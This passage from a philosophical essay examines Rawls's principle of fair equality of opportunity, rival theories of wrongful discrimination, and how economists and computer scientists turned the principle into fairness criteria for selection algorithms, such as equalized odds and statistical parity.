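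Even at the higher figure, the quota is more likely to help than to harm, so the calculation alone cannot justify a ban. Taylor adds the moral premise that it is worse for a state to commit an injustice than to leave one uncorrected, and compares this to the liberal preference for letting the guilty go free over punishing the innocent. The comparison is imperfect because the candidates whom biased selectors reject while the injustice goes uncorrected are innocent too. The calculation also favours small quotas over none. In the first case, raising the share from 10% to 12% does harm only if the just share is below 11%, which has a probability of about 4%.

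Taylor allows for this in his exception. A small, temporary quota may be justified if people are confident that the group's just share is much higher than its current one, if milder measures have failed, and if the quota would enable those measures to work. His example is firefighting, where two decades of milder measures had not reduced the discrimination and harassment that put women off joining. A modest quota could bring in enough women to support each other and begin to change the firehouse culture, and ordinary recruitment could then take over.

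Rawls himself may have been more permissive. According to Freeman, whom Taylor cites, Rawls said in lectures that preferential treatment could be a proper, temporary remedy for the present effects of past discrimination, though not part of fair equality of opportunity in a just society. Nagel recalled Rawls saying in conversation, after the Supreme Court's 1978 *Bakke* decision on the use of race in university admissions, that it was important to defend the constitutionality of affirmative action. Taylor concludes that if Rawls had points or quotas in mind, his own theory would have given him little support.

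## Which selections count as wrongful discrimination

On the inclusive reading, fair equality of opportunity forbids bigoted selection even when the biases cancel out. To apply this ban, one has to know which selections are bigoted. One test is whether the employer chose the best-qualified candidate, which formal equality of opportunity already requires. This test has no clear result when prejudice makes a candidate more useful to the employer.

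### When prejudice pays

Arneson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes white workers who rebel against any supervisor who is not white. Their employer may have no prejudice and just want a supervisor the workers will obey. If the best-qualified candidate is the one who will do most for the firm, being white is a qualification for the post. Customers can create the same problem by refusing to buy goods that Jews or women had a skilled part in making.

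Competition will not necessarily end selection by bigotry. Drawing on the economists Gary Becker and George Akerlof, Arneson explains that employers who turn away good workers out of personal dislike have higher costs, so unprejudiced rivals may drive them out of business. But if customers and workers share the prejudice, employers who go along with it are more profitable than those who don't.

Defining qualification as skill at the work itself would be too narrow, because some posts call for something else. A mediocre hockey player who starts fights may sell more tickets than a better player, and a builder of cheap houses has no use for a superb carpenter who refuses to do shoddy work. Arneson therefore defines the best-qualified candidate as the one whose hiring would do most for the morally legitimate aims of the enterprise. This definition still does not exclude the white supervisor,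 because making a profit is a legitimate aim. So he adds that the means must not be wrongfully discriminatory, and that an employer may not count the gain from satisfying desires that themselves violate equality of opportunity.

With these additions, the definition classifies the supervisor's case correctly. But it now relies on the idea of wrongful discrimination, so it can't explain which discrimination is wrongful. In *Discrimination*, the legal philosopher John Gardner says that people sometimes ought not to disadvantage someone even for a valid reason, because they must exclude that reason from consideration. The workers' hostility gives the employer a real reason to hire a white supervisor, but the employer must ignore that reason. Gardner leaves the choice of which reasons to exclude to society and the law, so that choice still needs grounds.

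A ban on considering race or sex would rule out too much. Few people object when a theatre casts a black actor as Othello, or when a clinic hires a female gynaecologist because its patients feel more comfortable with a woman. Arneson points out that the clinic's case depends on why the patients want a woman. If they simply dislike men, hiring to suit them seems to violate formal equality. So does hiring a man because the patients think a doctor's authority properly belongs to men. In each case the clinic's motive is to give patients the doctor they want, so we have to examine the patients' attitudes as well as the selector's motives.

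Arneson's last hard case involves no hostility. A firm hires a lawyer whose rich friends will bring in business over another applicant who is better at legal work. Arneson's definition permits this, though he accepts that some people would call it a violation. Rawls's formula gives a clearer answer. The hired lawyer has these friends because he or she comes from a wealthy family. If such connections regularly decide who gets hired, equally talented and ambitious people will have unequal prospects, which is unfair even if no selection is bigoted.

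### Accurate averages

An employer may also disadvantage a group because of a belief about it that is true on average. In another of Arneson's examples, a factory owner wants workers with steady attendance and knows that young African Americans are absent somewhat more often than other young people. Checking each applicant would cost money, so the owner rejects every application from a young African American. This is statistical discrimination, which means using group membership as evidence of a trait the selector has good reason to care about.

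Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for 40 posts, and that 10 members of A and 15 members of B would be unreliable workers, often absent. If the employer picks at random from all 200, about five of the 40 workers will be unreliable. If the employer picks at random only from A, about four will be. Excluding B spares the firm about one unreliable worker, but it denies 85 reliable members of B a one-in-five chance of a post.

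Arneson argues that this need not violate formal equality of opportunity. Employers have to judge applicants by relevant criteria, but it would be excessive to make them spare no expense in finding out who is best. He also rejects the popular idea that selectors should treat everyone as a unique individual and ignore statistics. He points out in his 2006 article that even an applicant's own record of absences is only a statistical guide to how often that person will turn up.

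This is a good reply to objections to statistics as such, but group averages have a further drawback. A reliable worker who interviews badly at one factory may do better at the next. But if every factory uses the same average, they all reject a reliable member of B, however hard that person tries. Averages can also sustain themselves. Arneson describes managers who refuse to promote a woman because they assume she will soon leave to raise children. Women who foresee this have less reason to acquire the skills that promotion requires, and their lower investment then seems to confirm the managers' assumption. An employer with no hostility to women can thus stunt their ambition.

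US employment law, as Arneson describes it, is stricter than formal equality. An employer may not reject people for their race or sex, even on the basis of an accurate generalization about the group. The law also covers disparate impact, where a neutral-looking test leaves a protected group with a smaller share of an employer's hires than of the relevant labour pool. The employer can defend the test as job-related and necessary to the business, unless someone proposes another test that works equally well without the disparity. Some critics think this makes individual employers pay for a social goal that everyone should pay for. Arneson replies that this can be fair if employers are well placed to advance a worthwhile goal at little cost to themselves.

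### Hostility and harm

Arneson has proposed two accounts of wrongful discrimination. In the first, from his 1999 article, society should forbid discrimination that causes significant harm, if a ban would prevent the harm without causing comparable harm elsewhere. Other things being equal, it should permit discrimination that "neither expresses hostile attitudes nor causes significant harm to anyone". Neither rule covers hostile discrimination that does no harm. Clayton (2012), in *Equality, Justice and Legitimacy in Selection*, gives an example from the legal scholar Patrick Shin, in which a racist employer rejects a black applicant who was plainly unqualified anyway. According to Clayton, Shin holds that the rejection is permissible but the employer's conduct is still objectionable.

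In his 2006 article, Arneson argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when someone treats a person differently because of unwarranted animus or prejudice against people of that type. Animus is hostility or aversion. Prejudice is a belief formed in a culpably careless or biased way, and it can be flattering or even true. For example, some opponents of American slavery attributed unrealistically noble qualities to enslaved people, and on Arneson's account, treating people differently because of such a belief could be wrongful discrimination.

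Arneson rejects the alternative view that wrongful discrimination violates a right of the best-qualified candidate. He imagines owning one of several doughnut shops in a neighbourhood, announcing that he will hire on a whim, and choosing Fred to work at the till. This may irritate better-qualified applicants, but he doubts that it violates their rights. The example is persuasive for a doughnut shop but less so for a hospital or a government department, where selectors have duties to the public.

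The hardest case for the 2006 account is a profit-seeker in a society with a racial caste system. Under the Jim Crow customs of the American South, African Americans could get only menial jobs. An employer with no animus or prejudice might follow this custom because customers will reward it. Arneson argues that this employer acts wrongly by helping to maintain other people's wrongful discrimination. In a second version of the case, nobody in the society is prejudiced, and every employer follows the custom because it is profitable. Arneson accepts that none of these employers is a wrongful discriminator, though they act as if they were and harm people unfairly.

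I don't find this convincing. A qualified black engineer whom every firm turns away because of her race has the same complaint whether the managers despise her or only pretend to. Arneson can condemn the pretending managers' conduct as a kind of exploitation, but it is odd for an account of wrongful discrimination to leave out a complete racial caste system.

The 1999 version handles this case better because the engineer suffers significant harm. But it needs a definition of harm, which *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* raises as a problem for Arneson. If harm means the frustration of a person's wishes, women who have resigned themselves to never getting promoted are not harmed when a firm passes them over. Arneson could measure harm by lost income and opportunities instead. Lindblom thinks the best objective measure is damage to a person's standing as an equal citizen,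 which would make Arneson's principle almost the same as Rawls's.

### Demeaning treatment

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong if and only if it demeans someone, which means treating them in a way that denies their equal moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on its meaning, not on what the selector feels. Hellman can therefore condemn the unprejudiced Jim Crow employers, because in their society refusing skilled work to African Americans marks them as inferior. Her account also explains why ordering pupils to sit on the left or right of a hall by skin colour is offensive in a way that seating them by surname is not, even if the seats are equally good.

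The best counterexample involves people rejected because the selector regards them too highly. In *Discrimination and Equality of Opportunity*, Knight (2017) describes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's example of an employer who refuses to give a lowly job to a Brahmin, a member of the highest Hindu caste, because he thinks Brahmins are too good for it. Knight adds that many Brahmins are unemployed as a result and that nobody else wants the jobs. The employer seems to wrong them without demeaning them. Arneson offers a similar case, in which a religion bars women from nearly all paid work because it reveres them. Hellman could reply that such reverence is really a way of subordinating women, but it is harder to say this about Brahmins.

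Arneson also doubts that demeaning treatment is always wrongful discrimination. A society might give less weight to the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities because it believes they lack the rational capacities of full persons. He suggests that this could demean them without being wrongful. Many readers will reject that suggestion, so it is a weak objection to Hellman. Clayton takes a more moderate position, on which demeaning selections are unjust, but other selections can also be unjust because of their effects or because they set tougher criteria for some applicants without justification. A university may require only overseas applicants to prove they know the language of instruction, but it may not demand higher marks from women without a good reason.

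### Lost opportunity

In *What's so Bad about Discrimination?* (2012), the political philosopher Shlomi Segall argues that discrimination is bad when and because it undermines equality of opportunity. Knight reports that in Segall's later work this means equal opportunity for welfare, the luck egalitarian standard. Because Segall judges discrimination by its result, he can count the harm to the unemployed Brahmins and to reliable members of group B without asking what any employer felt or expressed.

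Arneson can also object to harmful patterns that nobody intended. His 2006 article uses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people who merely prefer not to live as a minority in their neighbourhood end up almost completely segregated. If black families are poorer, their children may lose valuable contact with richer and better-educated neighbours. Arneson thinks a state could rightly pass a fair housing law to protect these children, but that their race has no moral importance in itself, so the case for the law would be the same if they were green. Segall finds this implausible because it gives no weight to a group's history of disadvantage.

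Discrimination that leaves opportunities equal is a problem for Segall's view. The philosopher Sophia Moreau imagines a community where equal numbers of restaurants exclude Jews, Muslims and other groups. She thinks this is still discrimination, even though nobody has fewer places to eat. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a multiracial committee on which each applicant loses because of some member's racist vote, so that no race does worse than another. Both cases are smaller versions of the society in which employers' biases cancel out. In a real case, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to everyone rather than let black and white residents swim together, and the Supreme Court found no denial of equal protection.

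Segall discusses such examples and maintains his account. But if discrimination is bad only because it makes opportunities unequal, it is hard to explain what was bad about closing the pools, unless one adds that black residents had fewer alternatives. Arneson's encyclopedia entry repeats a joke by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during a student protest. Morgenbesser said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, because "they were beating everybody". Someone who cared only about equality would have to think that the police improved matters in one respect by beating more people.

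Matt Cavanagh, another critic, objects that appeals to equality make racism look like any other unequal treatment, when people are especially angry about racism. An employer who thinks black applicants are inferior and one who favours tall applicants may undermine equal opportunity to the same degree. Segall could accept this and say that the racist employer commits a second wrong, but he would then need an account of that wrong like Hellman's or Arneson's.

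### Equal standing

On the Rawlsian account that Lindblom defends, discrimination is unjust when it is incompatible with a society of free and equal citizens. Lindblom uses this test to answer Arneson, who asks what could be wrong with casting a black actor as Martin Luther King or with having mostly white quarterbacks in American football. Casting a man who looks like King does not imply that other actors have a lower status. The shortage of black quarterbacks might be a problem, because people's admiration for sporting heroes affects how they regard the groups those heroes come from. Lindblom thinks justice advanced when Jackie Robinson broke the colour bar in major league baseball, even if the poorest Americans gained no money from it.

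On this account, the unprejudiced caste system, the Jackson pool closures and the employers whose biases cancel out are all wrong, and no rival account handles these cases as well. It has difficulty with prejudice against people whom nobody else looks down on. Arneson's example is an employer who discriminates against people with large earlobes out of animus. No society ranks its citizens by their earlobes, so the victims remain equal citizens, but the employer has still treated them badly. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination*, would say that this is not discrimination, because he reserves the word for differences in treatment between socially salient groups, those whose membership affects how people deal with each other in many parts of life. Restricting the word in this way doesn't explain what the employer did wrong.

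Lippert-Rasmussen's own theory has a related weakness. He thinks discrimination is wrong when it fails to produce the most valuable distribution of well-being, where benefits count for more if they go to people who are badly off or deserving. Knight objects that an employer might use religion to choose between two applicants who are otherwise alike. Since both would benefit equally from being chosen, the choice isn't wrong under this theory.

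Each of these theories seems to identify something that can make a selection wrong, and to fail when its author treats it as the only thing. Knight reaches a similar conclusion and proposes combining a principle of equal opportunity with Lippert-Rasmussen's theory. Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) goes further, and Lippert-Rasmussen's *Moreau on Discrimination* (2020) praises it for analysing several ways discrimination can be wrong. Such pluralism fits the hard cases, but it is less helpful when a selection is wrong in one way and beneficial in another. Arneson's next objection to Rawls depends on such a case.

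### Is the principle also too strong?

Arneson charges that Rawls's principle condemns some harmless selections. In his first example, a few gay people set up a small business as a communal workplace, and all the employees are gay. He complains that Rawls's principle forbids a large heterosexual majority from excluding gay people from most good jobs, and forbids the small business's hiring "also and equally". Under his own 1999 principle the cases differ, because the small business's hiring expresses no hostility and does nobody significant harm.

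Lindblom replies that the answer depends on the society. Where gay people are treated as less valuable, a good way to secure equal standing might be to allow all-gay firms and act firmly against firms that exclude gay people. The principle would object to both kinds of firm only where both undermined equal citizenship. On his reading, Arneson's own principle would not allow the all-gay firm if it grew out of understandable hostility to a homophobic society, or if it significantly harmed any heterosexual.

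The reply is convincing about equal standing, but on the inclusive reading Arneson is right that the gay business is a violation, however small. Under Rawls's formula alone, the answer depends on the chances people already have. Suppose bigotry has left gay applicants with a 20% chance of a good post, while equally talented and ambitious heterosexuals have a 30% chance. A gay business that raised gay applicants' chance to 21% would bring the society closer to satisfying the formula. But if the chances were already equal, the same business would violate it.

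In Arneson's second example, employers at winter resorts assume that people of Norwegian ancestry ski better than people of Asian ancestry, so an Asian applicant who is equally skilled and motivated has worse job prospects. Arneson sees no reason to think that this discrimination would crush anyone's self-respect or make equal citizenship a sham. He would restrict it only if it reduced the prospects of people who were already worse off.

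Lindblom answers that the example seems trivial because skiing jobs are trivial. If a single company did all the hiring in a small town and used the same reasoning, people would react differently. He also denies that calling discrimination "statistical" excuses it, any more than calling a theft statistical would. That comparison is flawed, since people can avoid stealing but cannot avoid judging others on incomplete evidence. Lindblom accepts this and concludes that we should sometimes excuse statistical discrimination without regarding it as good or neutral. He thinks the Asian skier may suffer an injustice, but that a society has more urgent injustices to correct.

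In a variant, something in Chinese-American culture causes a child to do worse than an equally ambitious Nordic-American child. Lindblom takes this to mean that people around the child hold them back, perhaps kindly, and he objects to it for the same reason he objects to stunted ambition. The two philosophers now disagree little about the skiing examples. Both would leave the resorts alone for now, but Lindblom would call the situation a minor injustice, and Arneson would call it no injustice unless it made somebody badly off worse off.

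The upper-middle-class child is a more serious case. Arneson supposes that a society has done much to satisfy Rawls's principle, but the most talented children of affluent professionals still have slightly worse prospects than equally talented and ambitious children of the very rich. Under Rawls's ordering, the society must correct this before spending anything extra to raise the incomes of its poorest members.

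Lindblom finds the example very strange. He argues that if this is the only inequality of opportunity left, talented children from the poorest families must already be doing better than the children of professionals. The explanation might be racism, as when an Ivy League university restricted its intake of Jewish students, and Arneson agrees that such a policy was unjust. If the cause is instead a mishap in policy, Lindblom thinks parents in an otherwise equal society could reasonably object to it, though he admits that intuitions may differ.

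But the example does not have to be strange, because Arneson never says that all other inequalities are gone. Suppose that, among equally talented and ambitious children, 50% of the very rich, 48% of the professional class and 45% of the poor succeed. Rawls's ordering would require society to close both gaps before it did anything more for poor people with little talent. Lindblom's first reply does not apply to this version.

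Arneson makes the point more sharply by imagining a society in which only one person has the lowest level of native talent. Nobody equally talented can have better prospects, because nobody else has that level of talent, so the formula is satisfied for that person however little anyone does for them. Lindblom again answers that the principle aims at equal standing, which such neglect would violate. As with stunted ambition, his answer defends an ideal of citizenship well but does not refute the objection to Rawls's formula.

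### The talented and the worst off

This last example leads to Arneson's most general complaint, that for Rawls fairness to talent "trumps fairness to the worst off". Arneson calls Rawls's principle a compromise with meritocracy, the view that people with more native talent who develop it should have better prospects of good fortune. A society that follows the principle must equalise the prospects of equally talented and ambitious people even if this makes some of the worst off poorer than they need be.

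Arneson's encyclopedia entry describes a society that lets employers hire whomever they like, taxes high incomes heavily and spends the money on the poor. Employers tend to favour people from their own family or ethnic group, and one denies a woman a promotion because she is white and female. Suppose no other arrangement would leave the worst-off group as well off. Enforcing equal opportunity would then help this woman at the expense of someone poorer who was born with little talent. Both suffer from traits they did not choose, and Arneson suspects that people who side with the woman still half believe that talent deserves a reward.

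Arneson prefers what he calls the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. Suppose a gain counts three times as much for the poorest citizens as for the comfortable. Four units for a poor person then count as twelve, which outweighs ten units for a comfortable person but not twenty. Rawls's difference principle would favour the poorest in both cases. Arneson thinks this is too extreme, because it ranks an extra penny for a single worst-off person above any gain, however large, for any number of people who are slightly better off.

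Lindblom first answers that Arneson has confused the idea that positions should go to the most qualified with the idea that society should reward people for being talented. A society could choose its judges for their legal ability and pay them the same as porters. Rawls needs only the first idea, and his difference principle conflicts with the second. Utilitarians, who care only about total welfare, are not considered meritocrats, yet even they would usually want jobs to go to qualified people.

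Lindblom is clearly right on this point, and the label "meritocratic" doesn't help Arneson's argument. But the argument doesn't need the label, because someone who thought that talent deserved no reward could still ask why the woman's promotion should take priority over the poorer person's income.

His second answer addresses the ordering itself. Following the philosopher Thomas Pogge, Lindblom distinguishes two kinds of lexical priority. Under implementation priority, a government may not spend anything on the incomes of the poor until it has fully equalised opportunity, and he calls this "a bad and rather irrational idea". Under design priority, the ordering only describes a perfectly just society, and a government working towards one may tackle the worst injustices first. If many people are very poor and the inequality of opportunity is small, it should help the poor. Lindblom thinks followers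 of Rawls need only accept design priority, whatever Rawls himself intended.

This answers the objection that Rawls would neglect urgent poverty for the sake of tiny gains in opportunity. Lindblom acknowledges, however, that the objection still raises a question about the ideal. Suppose two societies have finished their reforms. In the first, equally talented and ambitious people have exactly equal prospects, and the poorest earn £20,000 a year. In the second, prospects are slightly unequal and the poorest earn £25,000. Under design priority, the first society is still the just one. Lindblom expects such conflicts to be rare, because equal opportunity usually makes an economy more efficient, and he points out that the poor in either society would be far from destitute.

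He also argues that the priority view is worse because it would justify a university's anti-Semitic admissions policy if that policy served the worst off, and it doesn't rule out slavery in principle. These are serious objections to using the priority view as a complete theory of discrimination. They don't show that equal opportunity must always come first, because one could give it great weight and still allow exceptions when the loss of opportunity was tiny and the gain to the poor was large.

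Rawls's defenders often say the strict ordering protects everyone's status as free and equal. Arneson replies that this assumes what they have to prove. If there were good reasons to relax the principle, free and equal people could accept them without losing status. Rawls's appeal to self-realisation through skilled work is more specific, and it identifies a real loss for the woman who missed her promotion. But the person with the least native talent is unlikely to get skilled work in either society, and the main difference for that person is £5,000 a year.

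## How Rawls's principle became a formula for algorithms

Economists turned fair equality of opportunity into an equation to test it on income data, and computer scientists later used the equation to judge algorithms. *Equality of opportunity and luck* (Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, 2009), a study of French incomes from 1979 to 2000, sorts the causes of a person's success into three kinds. Circumstances are causes that society does not accept as grounds for inequality, such as having a labourer for a father. Effort covers all the causes that society does accept, whether or not they involve trying hard. Luck is anything else that affects results, such as the Vietnam draft lottery, which could send only one of two similar young men into the army. Luck may make people unequal, but it must not favour people from one background over another.

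### The economists' condition

Their condition for equality of opportunity is:

*F*(*u* | *c*, *e*) = *F*(*u* | *c*′, *e*), for all circumstances *c* and *c*′ and every effort level *e*.

Here *u* is how well a person does, for example their income. The letter *c* stands for one set of circumstances and *c*′ for any other, while *e* is a single number that sums up a person's effort. The vertical bar means "among people with". *F* is a cumulative distribution, so *F*(*u* | *c*, *e*) is the share of people with circumstances *c* and effort *e* who end up with *u* or less. If 30% of labourers' children at a given effort level earn €20,000 or less, then 30% of lawyers' children at that level must too, and the shares must match at every other income.

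Equal averages are therefore not enough. If the labourers' children all earned €30,000, while half the lawyers' children earned €10,000 and half earned €50,000, the averages would match but the distributions would not. When the only possible results are getting a post and not getting it, though, the chance of getting the post describes the whole distribution. The condition then requires that people with the same effort have the same chance whatever their circumstances.

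Lefranc and colleagues point out that this equation becomes Rawls's principle if effort includes talent and ability, but they don't insist on that reading. Someone who thinks talent is as arbitrary as class could count it as a circumstance instead and get a different principle from the same equation.

French household surveys do not record effort, so the economists had to compare incomes by father's occupation alone. They found that inequality of opportunity had tended to fall. They also use an invented example to show how leaving out effort can mislead. In each of two backgrounds, equal shares of people get one, two, three and four units of income. In the first background, people who make little effort get one or two units and people who make a lot get three or four. In the second, people who make little effort get one or three units and people who make a lot get two or four. The overall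 distributions are identical, but hard-working people do better in the first background.

### One number for talent and ambition

Rawls compares people who are alike in native talent and ambition, whereas the equation compares people who have the same *e*. Two people can have the same *e* even if one is more talented and the other more ambitious.

Suppose that people score one or two points for talent and one or two for ambition, and that *e* is the total. Half of the people who score three are gifted but unambitious, and the other half are ambitious but less gifted. This is true of the rich and the poor alike. Their chances of a good post are as follows:

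| People with *e* = 3 | Gifted, unambitious | Less gifted, ambitious | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Poor | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The equation holds at this effort level because 40% of each class succeed. But the society violates Rawls's principle, since a gifted, unambitious rich person is three times as likely to succeed as a poor person with the same talent and ambition.

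The formula is easy to repair by replacing *e* with separate measures of talent, *t*, and ambition, *a*, and requiring *F*(*u* | *c*, *t*, *a*) = *F*(*u* | *c*′, *t*, *a*). Scanlon's account implies that an upbringing that never gave someone a good chance weakens the case for counting their ambition but not the case for counting their talent. A single number also can't reflect this difference, because it requires counting both or neither.

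### From incomes to predictions

The equation reached computer science after a dispute about COMPAS, software that many American states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. But COMPAS satisfied another plausible measure of fairness, because black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect algorithm cannot satisfy both measures if two groups reoffend at different rates.

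The proof left open which measure to prefer. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) offered a way to choose. They argued that several popular measures of fairness are the economists' condition combined with different moral assumptions, so one should choose a measure by asking which assumption is true in the case at hand. Later attempts to connect Rawls's principle with algorithms often start from their translation.

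In their model, an algorithm learns from past cases to predict a label. The true label, *Y*, is 1 if, say, a person would do a job well and 0 if not. The prediction, *Ŷ*, is 1 if the algorithm selects the person and 0 if it rejects them. Each person merits something for their effort, *D*, and actually gets something, *A*. Their advantage is the difference between the two:

*U* = *A* − *D*

An employee whose training and experience merit a salary of £40,000, but who gets £37,000, has an advantage of minus £3,000. An algorithm that gave everyone exactly what they merited would give everyone an advantage of zero. Real algorithms make mistakes that help some people and harm others, and Heidari and colleagues want people who merit the same outcome to have the same chance of each kind of mistake.

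To apply the economists' condition, they treat the algorithm as if it were a government policy. *D* takes the place of effort. Circumstances become a set of features, *Z*, for which people are not accountable, such as race, sex and perhaps postcode. The condition is now:

*F*(*u* | *z*, *d*) = *F*(*u* | *z*′, *d*), for all *z* and *z*′ and every *d*.

In the Rawlsian version, *D* must not depend on *Z* or on the algorithm. A luck egalitarian version, inspired by the economist John Roemer, instead ranks people's effort within their own group. Heidari and colleagues leave it to democratic choice, or to experts and the people affected, to decide which features people are accountable for. They acknowledge that the place of natural talent is controversial.

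### Two criteria from one condition

Suppose that what people get is the algorithm's decision, so *A* = *Ŷ*, and that what they merit is their true label, so *D* = *Y*. The derivation then has four steps:

1. The condition requires that, among people with the same *D*, the distribution of *U* is the same in every group.
2. Since *D* = *Y* and *A* = *Ŷ*, this means that, among people with the same true label, the distribution of *Ŷ* − *Y* is the same in every group.
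3. Among people with the same true label, *Y* is a fixed number. Subtracting it from *Ŷ* shifts every group's distribution by the same amount, so the distribution of *Ŷ* must itself be the same in every group.
4. *Ŷ* can only be 1 or 0, so its distribution is settled by the chance of selection. That chance must therefore be the same in every group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = *z*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = *z*′, *Y* = *y*), both for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0.

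The true positive rate is the chance of selection among people whose true label is 1, and the false positive rate is the chance among people whose true label is 0. An algorithm satisfies equality of odds if each rate is the same across groups. The steps also work in reverse, so under these assumptions equality of odds and the Rawlsian condition are equivalent.

Now suppose that everyone merits the same, so *D* = 1 for all, and comparing people with the same *D* means comparing everybody. *U* is 0 for people the algorithm selects and −1 for people it rejects. For the distribution of *U* to be the same in each group, the algorithm must select the same share of each group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = *z*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = *z*′). This is statistical parity, also called demographic parity.

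Subtracting *D* makes no difference in either derivation. If one compares only people with the same *D*, subtracting it from each cannot change whether their prospects are equal, so the result depends entirely on who counts as meriting the same.

Using equality of odds as a Rawlsian test assumes that everyone with the same true label has the same merit. This is plausible if the label records what people can fairly be held responsible for. Heidari and colleagues warn that the label may instead reflect past injustice, and a biased label would make the test unreliable. Even an accurate label typically records developed skill, whereas Rawls compares people by native talent.

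Statistical parity assumes that everyone merits the same, whatever they have done or could do. This would suit a town that has too few free swimming lessons for its children and considers them all equally entitled to one, but it suits the choice of surgeons much less well. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the assumption with an invasive medical examination that benefits patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. The example doesn't really fit, because their derivation also assumes that being selected benefits everyone. If the examination harms healthy patients, the condition requires the algorithm to make the right decision for the same share of each group, not to examine the same share.

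### A worked example

A company has 94 traineeships to fill. It has 100 applicants from rich families, of whom 60 would do the job well, and 100 from poor families, of whom 30 would. The table shows what three algorithms might do.

| | Equal odds | Equal shares | Equal true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable rich applicants selected (of 60) | 48 | 42 | 48 |
| Unsuitable rich applicants selected (of 40) | 8 | 5 | 15 |
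| Suitable poor applicants selected (of 30) | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| Unsuitable poor applicants selected (of 70) | 14 | 20 | 7 |
| True positive rate (rich / poor) | 80% / 80% | 70% / 90% | 80% / 80% |
| False positive rate (rich / poor) | 20% / 20% | 13% / 29% | 38% / 10% |
| Share selected (rich / poor) | 56% / 38% | 47% / 47% | 63% / 31% |

The equal-odds algorithm satisfies the Rawlsian condition if the true label is what people merit. In each class, 20% of suitable applicants have an advantage of −1, because they merit a place and don't get one, and 20% of unsuitable applicants have an advantage of +1, because they get a place they don't merit. Everyone else has an advantage of 0. But if all 200 applicants merit a place, the same algorithm violates the condition, because 62% of the poor and only 44% of the rich are denied one.

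The equal-shares algorithm satisfies statistical parity, since 47% of each class get a place. But it violates equality of odds, because a suitable poor applicant has a 90% chance of getting a place and an equally suitable rich one has a 70% chance.

With these applicants, no useful algorithm could satisfy both criteria. If suitable applicants had a better chance than unsuitable ones, and the two rates were the same in each class, the class with more suitable applicants would always get more places. Both criteria could hold only if suitability made no difference to an applicant's chances, as in a lottery.

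### The measure called "equality of opportunity"

The algorithm in the last column satisfies neither criterion. But it does satisfy the measure that many computer scientists know as equality of opportunity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equality of odds, which they called "equalized odds", and then a weaker measure, which they named "equal opportunity". The weaker measure requires only equal true positive rates:

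P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = *z*, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z* = *z*′, *Y* = 1)

If a bank uses this measure, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The measure sets no requirement for people who would default.

In the example, an unsuitable rich applicant has almost four times the chance of an unsuitable poor one. Hardt's measure permits this because it applies only to people who merit a place. The economists' condition does not, because it has to hold at every level of effort. In this respect it is closer to Rawls's principle, which requires equal prospects for people with equal talent, however much or little they have. A society would violate that principle if it found comfortable posts for the untalented children of the rich but not for the untalented children of the poor.

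Hardt and colleagues proposed their measures for practical reasons. They objected that statistical parity can rule out a perfectly accurate algorithm, as it would here if an algorithm chose exactly the 60 rich and 30 poor applicants who would do well. Statistical parity also allows a company to choose carefully from one group and carelessly from another, as long as the shares match. A perfect algorithm always satisfies both equality of odds and equal true positive rates, and an auditor can check both from records of decisions, outcomes and group membership, without knowing how the algorithm works.

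Their method adjusts a trained algorithm's decisions without changing the algorithm itself, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group. They hoped this would improve incentives. If a bank's algorithm predicts badly for a minority, the bank can no longer leave the minority to bear the harm, so it has a reason to collect better information about them.

### Is conditional statistical parity closer to Rawls?

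Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, denies that equal true positive rates capture what Rawls meant. Rawls's principle also calls for support such as subsidised tutoring, which no rule for choosing between applicants can provide. Buijsman thinks the natural test for such a rule is whether an applicant's social and economic background causally affects the result. Since reliable causal models are rare, Buijsman recommends statistical parity, or a conditional form of it, as a simpler alternative. Buijsman argues that talent is equally distributed between groups, so truly equal opportunities would lead to equal selection rates. Enforcing equal rates may also help to equalise opportunities where they are still unequal.

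Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, define the conditional form. It requires an algorithm to select the same share of each group among people who have the same unprotected attributes, *B*, such as education and experience:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *B* = *b*, *Z* = *z*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *B* = *b*, *Z* = *z*′)

Conditional statistical parity is the economists' condition with *B* in place of *e*. If *B* recorded native talent and ambition, conditional statistical parity would be Rawls's principle applied to one decision. Equality of odds has the same form, with *Y* in place of *e*. These translations of Rawls's principle therefore differ only in their proxy for talent and ambition, which no company can observe.

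None of the options is very good. Schooling affects who would do a job well, so the true label partly reflects circumstances. Education and experience reflect them even more directly. A company that required parity only among applicants with the same degree would ignore every advantage that rich families have in obtaining degrees. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it does not condition on anything. But it matches Rawls's principle only if the groups are alike in both talent and ambition, and Buijsman's argument mentions only talent. If the rich are more often ambitious, as in the example for Gomberg's reading, statistical parity forbids a difference in success that Rawls's principle allows.

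Buijsman would require parity only for access to positions, as in hiring and education, and would judge other decisions by the difference principle. With loans, parity can harm the people it is meant to help. Buijsman cites a study of mortgage applications in which a fairness adjustment cut the gap in approval rates between black and other applicants from 17.4% to 1.46%, but increased false positives by 362%. These are loans that the borrower cannot repay, so black applicants may well have ended up poorer.

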